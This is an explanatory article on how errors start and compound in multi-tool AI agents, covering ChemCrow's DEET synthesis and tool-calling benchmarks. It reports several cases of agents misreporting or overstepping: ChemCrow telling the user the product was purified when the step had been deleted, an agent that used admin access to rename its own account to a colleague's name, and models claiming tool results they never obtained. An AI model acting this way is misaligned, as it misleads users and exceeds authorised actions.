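# How errors arise and compound in AI agents that use many tools

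## What is a multi-tool agent, and what counts as an error in one?

A multi-tool agent is a language model that works on a task by calling external tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools can include a web search, a database lookup, a command line or a laboratory robot, and the model chooses which one to call next. Most calls depend on the output of an earlier call, so a wrong value near the start of a run can pass through every later call without triggering an error message. Research on agent reliability examines how often individual calls go wrong and how those errors affect the rest of the run.

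The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which had models alternate between reasoning in words and acting on an outside environment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes this loop as still dominant.

### The loop, as ChemCrow ran it

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, has a loop simple enough for a reader to follow. Bran, Cox and colleagues built it by giving 18 tools to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, 2023). Some of the tools search the web or the scientific literature, run Python code, or ask the user a question. Others look up molecules, check them for hazards, or predict and plan reactions. One starts a synthesis on RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory that IBM Research makes available over the internet. GPT-4 learned about the tools from its prompt, which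 gave each tool's name, a plain-language explanation of its purpose, and its inputs and outputs.

The prompt also fixed the order of the model's output. The model first writes a Thought, a sentence or two on where the task stands and what it needs next. It then writes the name of a tool after the keyword Action and the input for that tool after Action Input. Text generation pauses while an ordinary program reads these two lines, tries to run the tool, and pastes the result into the model's text after the keyword Observation. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

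A tool call is a tool name together with its input, and a step is one round of thought, action and observation. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, builds the text the model receives and ends the run. *ReAct* points out that a thought doesn't change the outside environment and brings back no observation. A mistaken thought therefore does no damage until it affects a call or an answer.

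### Making DEET, link by link

One request to ChemCrow was to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. The 2023 ChemCrow paper lists four tools in order: search, name-to-structure conversion, reaction planning and execution. The log of the run, in the ChemCrow group's published notebooks (ur-whitelab's *chemcrow runs*), has five calls, because the agent also ran a safety check before execution.

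Each call depends on the one before. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls this trust, which it defines as "accepted dependence". One component trusts another to the extent that it cannot cope when the other is wrong. By that measure, the DEET run contains a great deal of trust.

The agent began by searching the web for a common insect repellent molecule and got back one word, DEET. It passed that word to Name2SMILES, a tool that converts chemical names into structures. Name2SMILES didn't receive the user's request, so it would also have processed the name of a weedkiller.

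SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, with letters for atoms, brackets for side branches, "=" for double bonds and digits to mark where a ring closes. The tool looked up DEET in a commercial catalogue, with a public database and a name-converting program as fallbacks, and returned CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1. This string was correct. It describes the same molecule as the DEET entry at NCATS, a US government research centre, although the characters differ because one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings. Nobody made that comparison during the run. The planning tool took the string as its target, so if it had received a well-formed string for a different molecule, it would have planned how to make that molecule instead.

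The planner is itself a predictive model. It found 16 candidate routes and selected one. A language model then translated the machine instructions into English, but it called the product "DETA", the usual abbreviation for a different chemical, diethylenetriamine. The error did no harm because the correct SMILES string appeared next to the wrong name, and the agent passed that string on to later steps.

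Next, the agent used a safety tool to check whether any of the substances was explosive. This tool queries a public database by common name, systematic name or registry number, according to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the paper. The agent instead sent a single string that joined the SMILES for DEET and the names of two starting materials with full stops. The tool returned a message that the molecule was not known to be explosive. A lookup that found no entry could have produced the same message, so it is weak evidence about any of the three substances. The agent treated it as clearance for all three and repeated it in the final answer.

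In its last call, the agent passed the robot tool only the SMILES string, not the plan it had just read. The robot tool requests its own plan, which has a separate identifier in the log. The RoboRXN platform then reports any instruction it cannot carry out, and a language model inside the tool edits the instructions until the platform accepts them. In this run, the model deleted the purification step. A person typed "yes", the robot carried out the remaining steps, and the agent received one sentence saying that the procedure was complete. In its final answer, the agent told the user that the DEET had been purified.

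Bran and colleagues report that this synthesis, like three others on the robot, yielded the intended compound. They also concede that anyone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time. The agent contributed by choosing which tools to use, in which order, and with which inputs. Good tools do not prevent errors in these choices, and Bran and colleagues warn that any tool becomes useless if it receives "garbage inputs".

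### The record of a run

A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each step s_t consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the agent and its surroundings between actions, including the parts that nobody can observe directly. This matters because a log can look orderly while a file, a database or the agent's working notes are already wrong.

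ChemCrow used GPT-4, which is now several model generations old, and its run of five calls was very short. In the 2,518 trajectories that Rahman and colleagues studied, the average was 33 steps for tasks in a computer terminal, 28 for repairing software and 10 for analysing biological data, and the longest runs reached 200. Over runs this long, even a small chance of error at each step creates a large chance of at least one error. Long runs are also partly a result of errors, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, as Wang and colleagues point out.

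Tool descriptions have changed too. ChemCrow described its tools to the model in plain language, whereas a tool today usually comes with a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts and their types. If a schema for the explosives check had required exactly one argument, a registry number in the standard format, the harness could have rejected the agent's jumbled string before the tool ran. It would still have accepted a well-formed number for the wrong chemical.

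### Fault, error and failure

Wang and colleagues borrow terms from dependable computing to separate three things in agents that ordinary speech calls "errors". A fault is a candidate cause. An error is a deviation in state, meaning that something in the agent's notes, its beliefs about the task or the outside world is no longer as it should be. A failure is a violation of the task's requirements.

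A run in a simulated software company illustrates the terms. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the office chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in as an administrator, and instead of searching the directory for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns, until the run ended with nothing copied. The fault is the decision to rename the account. The errors are the false entry in the user directory and, later, the agent's false belief that Alex had received the question. The failure is the missing repository and server. The renaming and the misdirected message determined the outcome, and they were the only two of the agent's 98 actions that changed anything outside it.

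An error does not always lead to failure. In another log from ur-whitelab, a user asked for a synthesis plan for nitroglycerin. The agent called the explosives check with a SMILES string, and the tool returned a message that it needed a valid registry number. The agent looked the number up with a different tool, called the check again, learned that the compound is explosive and declined to give a plan. It was able to correct its first call because the tool had reported the problem. In the DEET run, a check of the same name received an even stranger input but returned a reassuring sentence, so the agent had nothing to react to. Avižienis and colleagues call an error "detected" if a message or signal indicates its presence and "latent" if none does.

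Latent errors can also disappear by luck. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to failure depends partly on redundancy, which may be unintentional, and partly on whether the system ever uses the faulty piece of state. The name "DETA" illustrates both. The planner's output identified the product twice, once wrongly and once correctly, and no later call used the wrong version. Otherwise, the error reaches a component's output, and that component's failure becomes a fault for the next. The 2004 paper was about hardware and conventional software, but its description fits a chain of tool calls with little adjustment.

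Whether a run has failed depends on what the task was. Wang and colleagues describe a task as an outcome to reach, conditions that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions and a budget. If Alex had somehow answered, the chat agent could have delivered its server and still broken the rules, because nobody had authorised it to edit the user directory. The DEET run is harder to judge. The user asked for a synthesis and got one, and the request did not mention purity, so on a narrow reading the task succeeded and the false word in the answer was a harmless error. A chemist who relied on that word would disagree. Judging a run also takes a competent assessor. In ChemCrow's own evaluation, a GPT-4 grader favoured answers that expert chemists had marked down.

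Rahman and colleagues count a step as the agent's error only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time, and that led away from any path that could still solve the task. They judge the agent's thoughts and actions, never the observations it receives. If a database returns the wrong structure and the agent has no reason to doubt it, the run is in an erroneous state, but the agent has made no mistake. Under the same rule, a run can contain a mistake and still succeed if a later step offsets it.

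### Where a call can go wrong

Albayaydh and colleagues report four groups of tool errors, taken from research on testing web services: errors in choosing the tool, specifying its input, executing it and interpreting its output. A long chain of tool calls needs a fifth group, for errors in what happens to a result after the agent has read it.

In the chat example, the agent chose the wrong tool, opening the user administration page when a directory search would have been enough. Errors in choosing a tool also include calls that an agent repeats needlessly. In both explosives checks, the agent chose a suitable tool but wrote its arguments badly.

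A tool can fail even when the agent calls it correctly. In the log for one of ChemCrow's catalysts, the robot platform reported that it did not recognise an ingredient, and a person had to type in a rule for renaming it. The paper says robot procedures are repaired without human intervention, but this log does not fully support that claim.

It is harder to check whether an agent reads a tool's result correctly. Bran and colleagues asked ChemCrow five times to predict the products of a reaction under two catalysts and explain the difference. The prediction tool returned the correct products every time. In two of the five runs, GPT-4 described one of the products as a trans-alkene, a molecule with a particular arrangement around a carbon–carbon double bond, although its SMILES string contained no "=", the symbol for a double bond. The explanation was wrong from that point on, even though every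 tool had worked.

The false report that the DEET had been purified arose when GPT-4 carried the result forward. The plan included a purification step, with a note that the software could not yet turn it into an instruction for the robot. The robot tool deleted the step and returned only a message that the procedure had finished. GPT-4 combined the plan with this message and reported that the whole plan had been carried out.

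## How does an agent get the tool call itself wrong?

A model can get a tool call wrong before the tool runs, by naming the wrong tool or writing the wrong arguments. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these mistakes into seven types: too few calls, wrong argument values, invented argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented tool names and invalid formatting. Its benchmark has 150 requests on subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight, and human annotators marked the acceptable sequences of calls for each one. The best model tested, an early-2024 version of GPT-4, completed 73% of the requests. The models tested are now old, but the list of types is still useful, and later studies mostly divide the same mistakes more finely.

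### Choosing the tool

An agent can choose a tool that exists but does the wrong job. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about notes tagged "household". The agent should call `getV2Notes` but calls `putV2NotesById(...)`. In REST APIs, "get" normally marks an operation that reads data and "put" one that overwrites it, so the mistake could change a record the user only wanted to see.

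Bandlamudi and colleagues turned 88 operations from three business applications into tools and wrote 747 test cases for them. In each test, the agent had to pick the right tool from a set with similar descriptions. They compared models on 629 of these cases. The agent chose the wrong tool in 3% of them with Mistral-Large and 1% with Llama-3.1-405B, two large open models from 2024. Kokane and colleagues found lower accuracy when tool names differed only slightly, as with `get_patent_with_title` and `get_patent_with_title_and_date`. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates across several benchmarks also tend to grow with the number and variety of tools available.

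An agent can also call a tool that does not exist. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle errors in tool calls, treats this as a separate error from choosing an unsuitable tool. In a travel-planning test, one model shortened the tool name `Attraction_Finish_from_Step1_3Steps` and called `Attraction_Finish(...)`. The harness can reject this call immediately because the name isn't on its list of tools, but it can't reject `putV2NotesById` for that reason, since that name is on the list.

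Rejecting a bad tool call helps most when the rejection comes with an explanation. ToolScan's harness returned a list of the available tools when a model invented a tool name, and the valid arguments with their descriptions when it invented an argument name. Models often corrected themselves on the next attempt. When Kokane and colleagues turned these messages off, the models frequently repeated the same wrong name, and fewer requests succeeded.

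### Filling in the arguments

An agent that has picked the right tool can still leave out an argument. For example, ToolScan includes a tool that checks whether an internet domain is free to register. The call `checkDomainAvailability(availableonly=True)` would leave out the domain the user asked about. Kokane and colleagues count a missing required argument as a wrong value, whereas Bandlamudi and colleagues count it separately. They found it in 9% of cases with Mistral-Large and 19% with Llama.

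An argument can also have the wrong type. One model in ToolScan wrote `availableonly="True"`, and the quotation marks turned a true-or-false value into text. Bandlamudi and colleagues saw the same confusion with numbers (`'100'` for `100`) and single-item lists (`'Image'` for `['Image']`). Type errors appeared in 20% of their cases with Mistral-Large and 45% with Llama. The agent may also write a malformed call, which the harness cannot parse, such as `Search[query="latest fashion", top_k=10` with its closing bracket missing. Or it may invent an argument name, writing `releasestart=1970` for a film search that expects `startyear=1970`.

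Most of these mistakes can produce an error message, but a wrong value of the right type usually does not. In ToolScan, a user asked for jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 called `getJokeCategory(category='workplace', sortby='asc')`, which will return workplace jokes instead. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows both outcomes for a single argument. A user asks about Australia, and the tool expects a country abbreviation. The call fails if the agent writes `region='Australia'`, but `region='US'` succeeds and returns information about the wrong country.

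Bandlamudi and colleagues found wrong values in 18% of cases with Mistral-Large and 44% with Llama. Their count includes trivial slips, such as `'priority'` for `'Priority'`, so it overstates how often the agent misunderstood the request. The wording of the request also mattered. The researchers had a language model rate each request from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded. Requests that scored 2, which mostly listed the arguments one after another, led to an error-free run 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the most natural requests.

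Better tool descriptions removed many of these errors. Bandlamudi and colleagues added one example of a correct input to each description and reran Mistral-Large on 134 test cases from a ticketing application. Type errors fell from 50% of cases to 10%, wrong values fell from 33% to 7%, and the share of cases with no errors rose from 11% to 76%. The improved call printed in the paper has an extra letter in the user's email address, which may be a typo in the paper. If a model had made this error, the ticket would have had the wrong address even though every argument had the right name and type.

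### Calling too early, too often or too seldom

A call can be correct in itself but come before the agent has the inputs it needs. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated travel-planning task. The agent has to establish the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them in a fixed order and select one. Each tool returns a coded object that a later tool requires, so the agent can't skip a stage by guessing. In one error, the agent called `Location_Refinement_Step2(...)` straight after the search, although that tool needs the output of the first refinement step.

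Premature calls were the most common kind of invalid call, even though the prompt spelled out the correct order. Over 381 tasks, GPT-4o made 318 premature calls, DeepSeek-V3.1 314, Claude Sonnet 4 53, GPT-5 one and Gemini 2.5 Pro none. About one in five of GPT-4o's calls was invalid. Qian and colleagues attribute the errors to the models losing track of what they had already obtained. CostBench could catch every premature call because it had issued the coded objects itself. If the missing input is an ordinary customer number or date, however, an agent can make one up and the call may go through.

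Agents also repeat work. In the same benchmark, an agent called `Decide_Attraction_Preference(...)` and then `Attraction_Preference_and_Search(...)`, which repeats the first step. GPT-5 made almost no invalid calls but still made 11 repeated ones, about as many as GPT-4o. In ToolScan, small models got stuck sending the same failing call and often ran out of room for the calls they still needed. An unhelpful reply can start such a loop. Bandlamudi and colleagues observed this when a tool returned only "Bad request", which signals an error without indicating what to change.

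The most common error in ToolScan was making too few calls. In one example, a user asked for details of the film *Endgame* and where to stream it in the US. GPT-4 correctly called `getMovie(title='Endgame', type='movie')` but never called the tool that lists streaming services. GPT-4o scored 0.59 on this measure, where 1 means the error never occurs, and at least 0.88 on each of the other six. Checking each call individually can't catch this mistake, because every call the agent made was correct.

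### Where bad arguments come from

These counts don't explain why a model writes a bad argument. Xiong and colleagues looked for the causes by damaging the information that an agent relies on and recording which errors followed. They first collected runs by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and had three annotators label the problems until they agreed almost perfectly. This produced five categories:

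- **Missing information:** the agent leaves out an argument that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** the agent adds a restriction that nobody asked for, such as a limit on the number of results.
- **Hallucination name:** the agent invents an argument name.
- **Task deviation:** the value is acceptable to the tool but doesn't match the task.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value breaks the tool's rules on type, range or format.

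They then took 600 correct runs for each of four models and altered each run in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 altered runs per model. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation, for example by removing descriptions or stating the wrong data type. Four changed the user's request, and five changed what the tools returned. An altered run counted as a failure if the model's arguments no longer matched those of the original run.

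| Model | Task deviation, first detail of the request removed | Specification mismatch, wrong data type in the documentation | Missing information, argument descriptions removed | Task deviation, returned field names restyled | Invented argument names, highest rate under any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 21.5% | 22.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
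| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 24.0% | 15.3% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7% | 20.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

These failure rates were measured under deliberate damage, so they don't show how often the errors occur in normal use. The column for restyled field names is the closest thing to a baseline, because rewriting the names in camel case (`likeThis`) should hardly matter. Even so, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini departed from the original run about a fifth of the time, though some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs.

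Removing a detail from the request did far more harm. If the user no longer mentions a country, the model cannot know which country the original call contained. The models also had no chance to ask, because Xiong and colleagues used single-turn conversations. The experiment therefore shows how readily models fill a gap with a guess. Albayaydh and colleagues report that on *NoisyToolBench*, a separate benchmark of unclear requests, models also tend to make up a plausible value when they could have asked the user for the real one. Instead of guessing, some models in the Xiong experiment used another tool to look up the missing detail.

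Invented argument names, unlike the other errors, stayed rare whatever Xiong and colleagues damaged, so they concluded that this error comes mainly from the model itself, while the other four come mainly from its inputs. More than half of the failed runs contained more than one category of error, and a value that no longer fitted the task often accompanied the other kinds of mistake.

### What a schema can and cannot enforce

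Many bad calls break a tool's schema. One remedy is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing calls that don't fit the schema.

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each position, it assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter before that choice. The software first converts the schema into a set of rules for what may come next at any point in the call. At each position, it looks up the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

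p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u) if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

The software picks a token from this new distribution, updates its position in the rules and repeats the process until the call is complete. The model cannot leave out a closing bracket, because it cannot stop before writing one. Where the schema requires a number, the filter blocks quotation marks. It also blocks invented tool names and argument names, and forces the model to include required arguments. A call can then be malformed only if the output reaches its length limit and breaks off halfway.

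The filter has no information about which valid value is correct. Suppose a factory tool takes a `station_id`, the factory has six stations called S1 to S6, and the user asks about the bonding station, S4. After writing `{"station_id": "`, the model gives "BOND" a probability of 0.90 and "S" a probability of 0.06. If the schema only requires text, both continuations are valid, and the model will probably write "BOND". If the schema lists the six identifiers, the probability of "BOND" drops to 0 and that of "S" rises to 1.

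Suppose the model now has to choose a digit and gives a probability of 0.40 to "3", 0.30 to "4", 0.05 to each of the other four permitted digits, and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that the filter removes. After rescaling, "3" has a probability of 0.44 and "4" has 0.33. Software that always takes the most probable token will write S3, producing a well-formed call for the wrong station.

The filter can also make errors worse. If the user asks about a station that doesn't exist, the model still has to name one of the six, unless the schema includes an option such as "unknown". The filter also forces the model to follow any mistake in the schema. When Xiong and colleagues put wrong data types in the documentation, models broke the real specification in 21% to 24% of runs. With constrained decoding and the same mistake in the schema, they would have had to break it every time. The filter also does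 little to prevent errors outside the individual call, such as choosing the wrong tool, calling it twice or stopping too soon.

### The station that did not exist

The factory example comes from a real test in a simulated factory. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about an aircraft-parts line by querying a production database. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. When a user asked for trends in "non-conformances", meaning parts that fail inspection, at the bonding station, the agent queried the database for a station called `BOND-1`.

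The agent queried the database for a station name that did not exist. The query was valid, so the database returned an empty table, which the agent took to mean that the station had no recorded failures. It reported that quality there was excellent, but the bonding station had the highest rate of failed parts on the line that week. This is a silent failure, meaning that no error message or other visible sign of it appears at the end of the run. The agent compounded the error by misreading the empty table, but its first mistake was to invent a word in an argument of the tool call.

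Chethan, who works at Siemens, then measured how often this happens at six simulated sites, ranging from a drug factory to a warehouse, with 12 tools each. Chethan wrote one request for each tool at each site, 72 in total, in the language an engineer would use. Each request was run twice, once with a schema that accepted any text as an identifier and once with a schema that listed the identifiers that existed at that site and what each one stood for.

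With free text, the model invented the identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), using plausible names such as `CNC-BAY-A` and `TABLET-PRESS-1`. The rate ranged from 33% for the warehouse to 50% for the drug factory and the food plant. Only 14 calls returned correct results. Another 27 returned empty results, which the paper's text attributes to the invented identifiers but its results table lists as a separate group of valid queries. The counts add up to 72 only if the groups are separate, as in the table.

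With a fixed list, the model invented no identifiers, and all 72 calls returned correct results. As a second safeguard, if an agent does send `BOND-1`, the harness rejects the call before it reaches the database and returns the valid identifiers, so that the agent can try again with S4. To stop needless repetition, the harness also allows at most three rounds of calls per question, which cut the average from 11 calls to 4. Chethan checked 24 answers and found no factual differences, although three grouped the data differently, for instance by week instead of by day.

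A list of allowed values rules out invented identifiers by construction, so the fall from 43% to zero is less impressive than it looks. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list, without the added explanations, would probably have removed most of them. All 72 calls were also correct, which is more informative because the model could still have picked a real but wrong station. However, five of the sites had only six stations and the largest had 14, while real factories can have thousands of machines. Chethan expects models to cope with longer lists, but the experiment didn't test this.

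The 43% figure needs similar caution. It comes from one model, and Chethan warns against applying it to others. The free-text condition was also the weakest possible comparison, because its schema gave the model no identifiers to choose from. Chethan did not test simpler remedies, such as putting a few valid examples in the prompt. The fixed list was also easy to produce because the simulation's designers knew every station in advance. In an old factory with undocumented equipment, someone would first have to find the identifiers.

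### Which errors remain in newer models

The best-known public measure of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as a response to the lack of a standard benchmark. Albayaydh and colleagues summarise its results as strong on choosing a function for a single request, but much weaker when the agent has to keep track of information over several turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. They also report that cleaner formatting did not help models decide how many calls to make. On tasks that needed several functions, models in a dedicated function-calling mode got the number of calls wrong about 78 times on average, against 21 for models that received the tool descriptions as ordinary text.

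Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, released the current version, V4, in July 2025, adding tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to changes in format. These agentic tasks now make up 40% of the overall score, and conversations with several turns make up another 30%. The remaining 30% covers single requests, including some that none of the available tools can answer.

LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, listed 56 model variants on its *BFCL* page in late October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The top score dated from April. To reach 77.5, a model must average at least 68% on the agentic and multi-turn tasks, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest. The best models on the list are well short of perfect, but the overall scores don't show whether they lose points by inventing values, choosing the wrong tools or stopping too early.

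In CostBench's five-step tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models from 2025, made almost no invalid calls, but they did much worse at choosing between valid ones. The benchmark offers several sequences of tools that lead to the same result at different prices, and the agent has to find the cheapest. With five steps, GPT-5 found it in 96% of tasks and Gemini in 84%. With eight steps, the figures fell to 75% and 35%, although both models still reached the correct final answer in more than 90% of the tasks they finished.

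The errors most likely to persist in the newest models are those that schema validation doesn't catch: a plausible value that doesn't match the request, a real but unsuitable tool, a repeated call or a missing one. This is partly an inference, because the detailed counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Invented tool names and misplaced quotation marks are much easier to eliminate, since ordinary software can detect them without knowing what the user wanted.

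## What goes wrong after the tool has answered?

An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments, get the right data back and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for a company's share price, which is $212. The agent might skip the tool and answer $185 from memory. It might call the tool, get $212 and still answer $185. It might misread the result and report the day's high, $215, as the current price. It might give the correct price but add a closing time that the tool never returned. Or the tool might be out of date and return $198, which the agent passes on. A benchmark that checks only the price would mark four of these answers wrong without distinguishing their causes, and would pass the one with the invented closing time.

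### ToolFailBench: a test with planted values

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for failures that occur even when the tools work. It has 1,000 tasks, divided equally between finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool in 750 of them. The other 250 are controls, in which the model has the same tools but should answer directly.

Each of the 750 tool tasks uses a simulated tool that returns a value chosen to differ from the one a model is likely to remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the harness returns that value, and the model writes its answer with no further calls allowed.

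Each response to a tool task gets exactly one label:

- **Correct:** the model calls the expected tool and uses what it returns.
- **Tool-Skip:** the model makes no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the returned data.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a date or a status, that the result does not contain.

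On the controls, Unnecessary-Tool-Use means the model called a tool anyway. No label covers misunderstanding a result. A misread value would probably count as Result-Ignore, because the main test for that label is whether the expected value appears in the answer.

A rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, voted on each label. Soni added the language models because the program can mistake a faithful paraphrase for a failure, and together they overruled the program in 8.4% of judgments. Agreement among the three was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Result-Ignore it was only 0.53, partly because the label is rare.

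The table gives the results for the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns are percentages of the tool tasks, and the last is a percentage of the controls.

| Model | Correct | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary-Tool-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning | 84.1 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
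| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.5 | 19.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.1 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
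| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-4-27B-A4B | 73.5 | 24.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 71.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.0 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On average, the models skipped the tool in 19% of the tasks that needed it, ignored the result in 5% and added invented details in 1%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

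Models with similar scores can fail at different points. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini both got about 79% of the tool tasks right, but only 4% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures came after a successful call, compared with 32% of GPT-5.4-Mini's. Forcing a tool call could therefore remove nearly all of Qwen3.6-27B's failures but leave about a third of GPT-5.4-Mini's. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B also scored similarly on the tool tasks, at 65% and 63%, but Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the controls and Qwen2.5-7B on none.

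Soni's own main contrast is between Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 9% of the controls correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 98%. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model able to recognize when not to use tools. It is a weaker example of how similar total scores can hide different failures, because the two models are 16 points apart on the tool tasks.

The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the rule-based program measured a median rate of 12% in finance and under 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that share prices and market values the models remember compete with the figures a tool returns, but warns against concluding that finance is inherently harder.

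Soni left two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the ranking because they made no clean tool calls. For mistral-7b, this may have been partly due to the software that reads the model's calls. Several answers from the two models still named a tool and gave plausible figures, as if the models had used it. A log of executed calls is therefore better evidence of tool use than the agent's own account.

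### Misread results in longer tasks

ToolFailBench allows one round of tool use, so it can't show what happens when a model has to combine several results. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) has 485 questions that need a chain of tool calls. In one example used to generate the questions, an agent has to search the web for each country's meat consumption and heart attack rate, then pass the figures to a Python program to fit a line through them. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 62% of the questions correctly, and the average was 47%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

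Nath and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort the wrong answers into nine overlapping categories. They checked its choices and found them reasonably accurate, although GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the models tested. They give the counts only in a chart. One category covers agents that called the right tool but misunderstood its result, a failure ToolFailBench does not count separately. Another, "Hallucinated Information", combines agents that skipped the tool and made up an answer with agents that called it but failed to use the result properly. ToolFailBench counts these two failures separately, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

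Human annotators followed a model through each ToolComp task, marked every wrong step and rewrote it. Nath and colleagues then showed the 16 models pairs of steps, one wrong and one corrected, and asked which was better. The models scored 68% on average, where guessing would give 50%. Most did worst on steps between 60% and 80% of the way through a task. Nath and colleagues think this is where a model has to combine several earlier results into the input for its next tool call.

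People also labelled failures in *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,699 mathematics questions. A model has to answer them by combining small Python tools, 12,369 in all, which were made from the steps of worked solutions. For each of three small or older models, the labellers read 100 failed runs in which the right tools were available alongside five irrelevant ones, and they could give a run several labels.

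For every model, more than 90 of the 100 runs contained a "Thought Error". This label covers faulty reasoning, reasoning that contradicts a tool's result, and inventing a result without waiting for the tool. One instance anywhere in a run was enough, so it is unsurprising that nearly every failed run had one. The figure is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

The other labels separate the models better. Qwen 2.5-7B finished all but 8 of its 100 runs, but in 63 runs it produced two or more thoughts without using a tool result when it should have. Llama 3-8B had a bad plan in 89 runs and gave no final answer in 59. GPT-4o-mini repeated the same call in 67. Choi and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful ones.

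### When the tool itself is wrong

A model scores best on ToolFailBench's traps by always trusting the tool's value over its own memory, but this habit would mislead it if the tool were broken.

*Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of this problem, notes that bad inputs often trigger an error message, whereas most failures of the tool itself are "silent". According to Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the study found that models often accepted wrong outputs from a deliberately faulty calculator and in a planning task, and that a short disclaimer in the prompt helped them detect the errors.

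Real services have this fault too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs, which let programs query a service. Eleven responded to at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking result. Some ignored a filter with the wrong name, some dropped a misspelt value and some returned only part of a page. An agent that invents an argument name can therefore get a normal-looking answer to a different question, whereas a strict schema would reject the name. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation of nine APIs, unprotected agents gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time.

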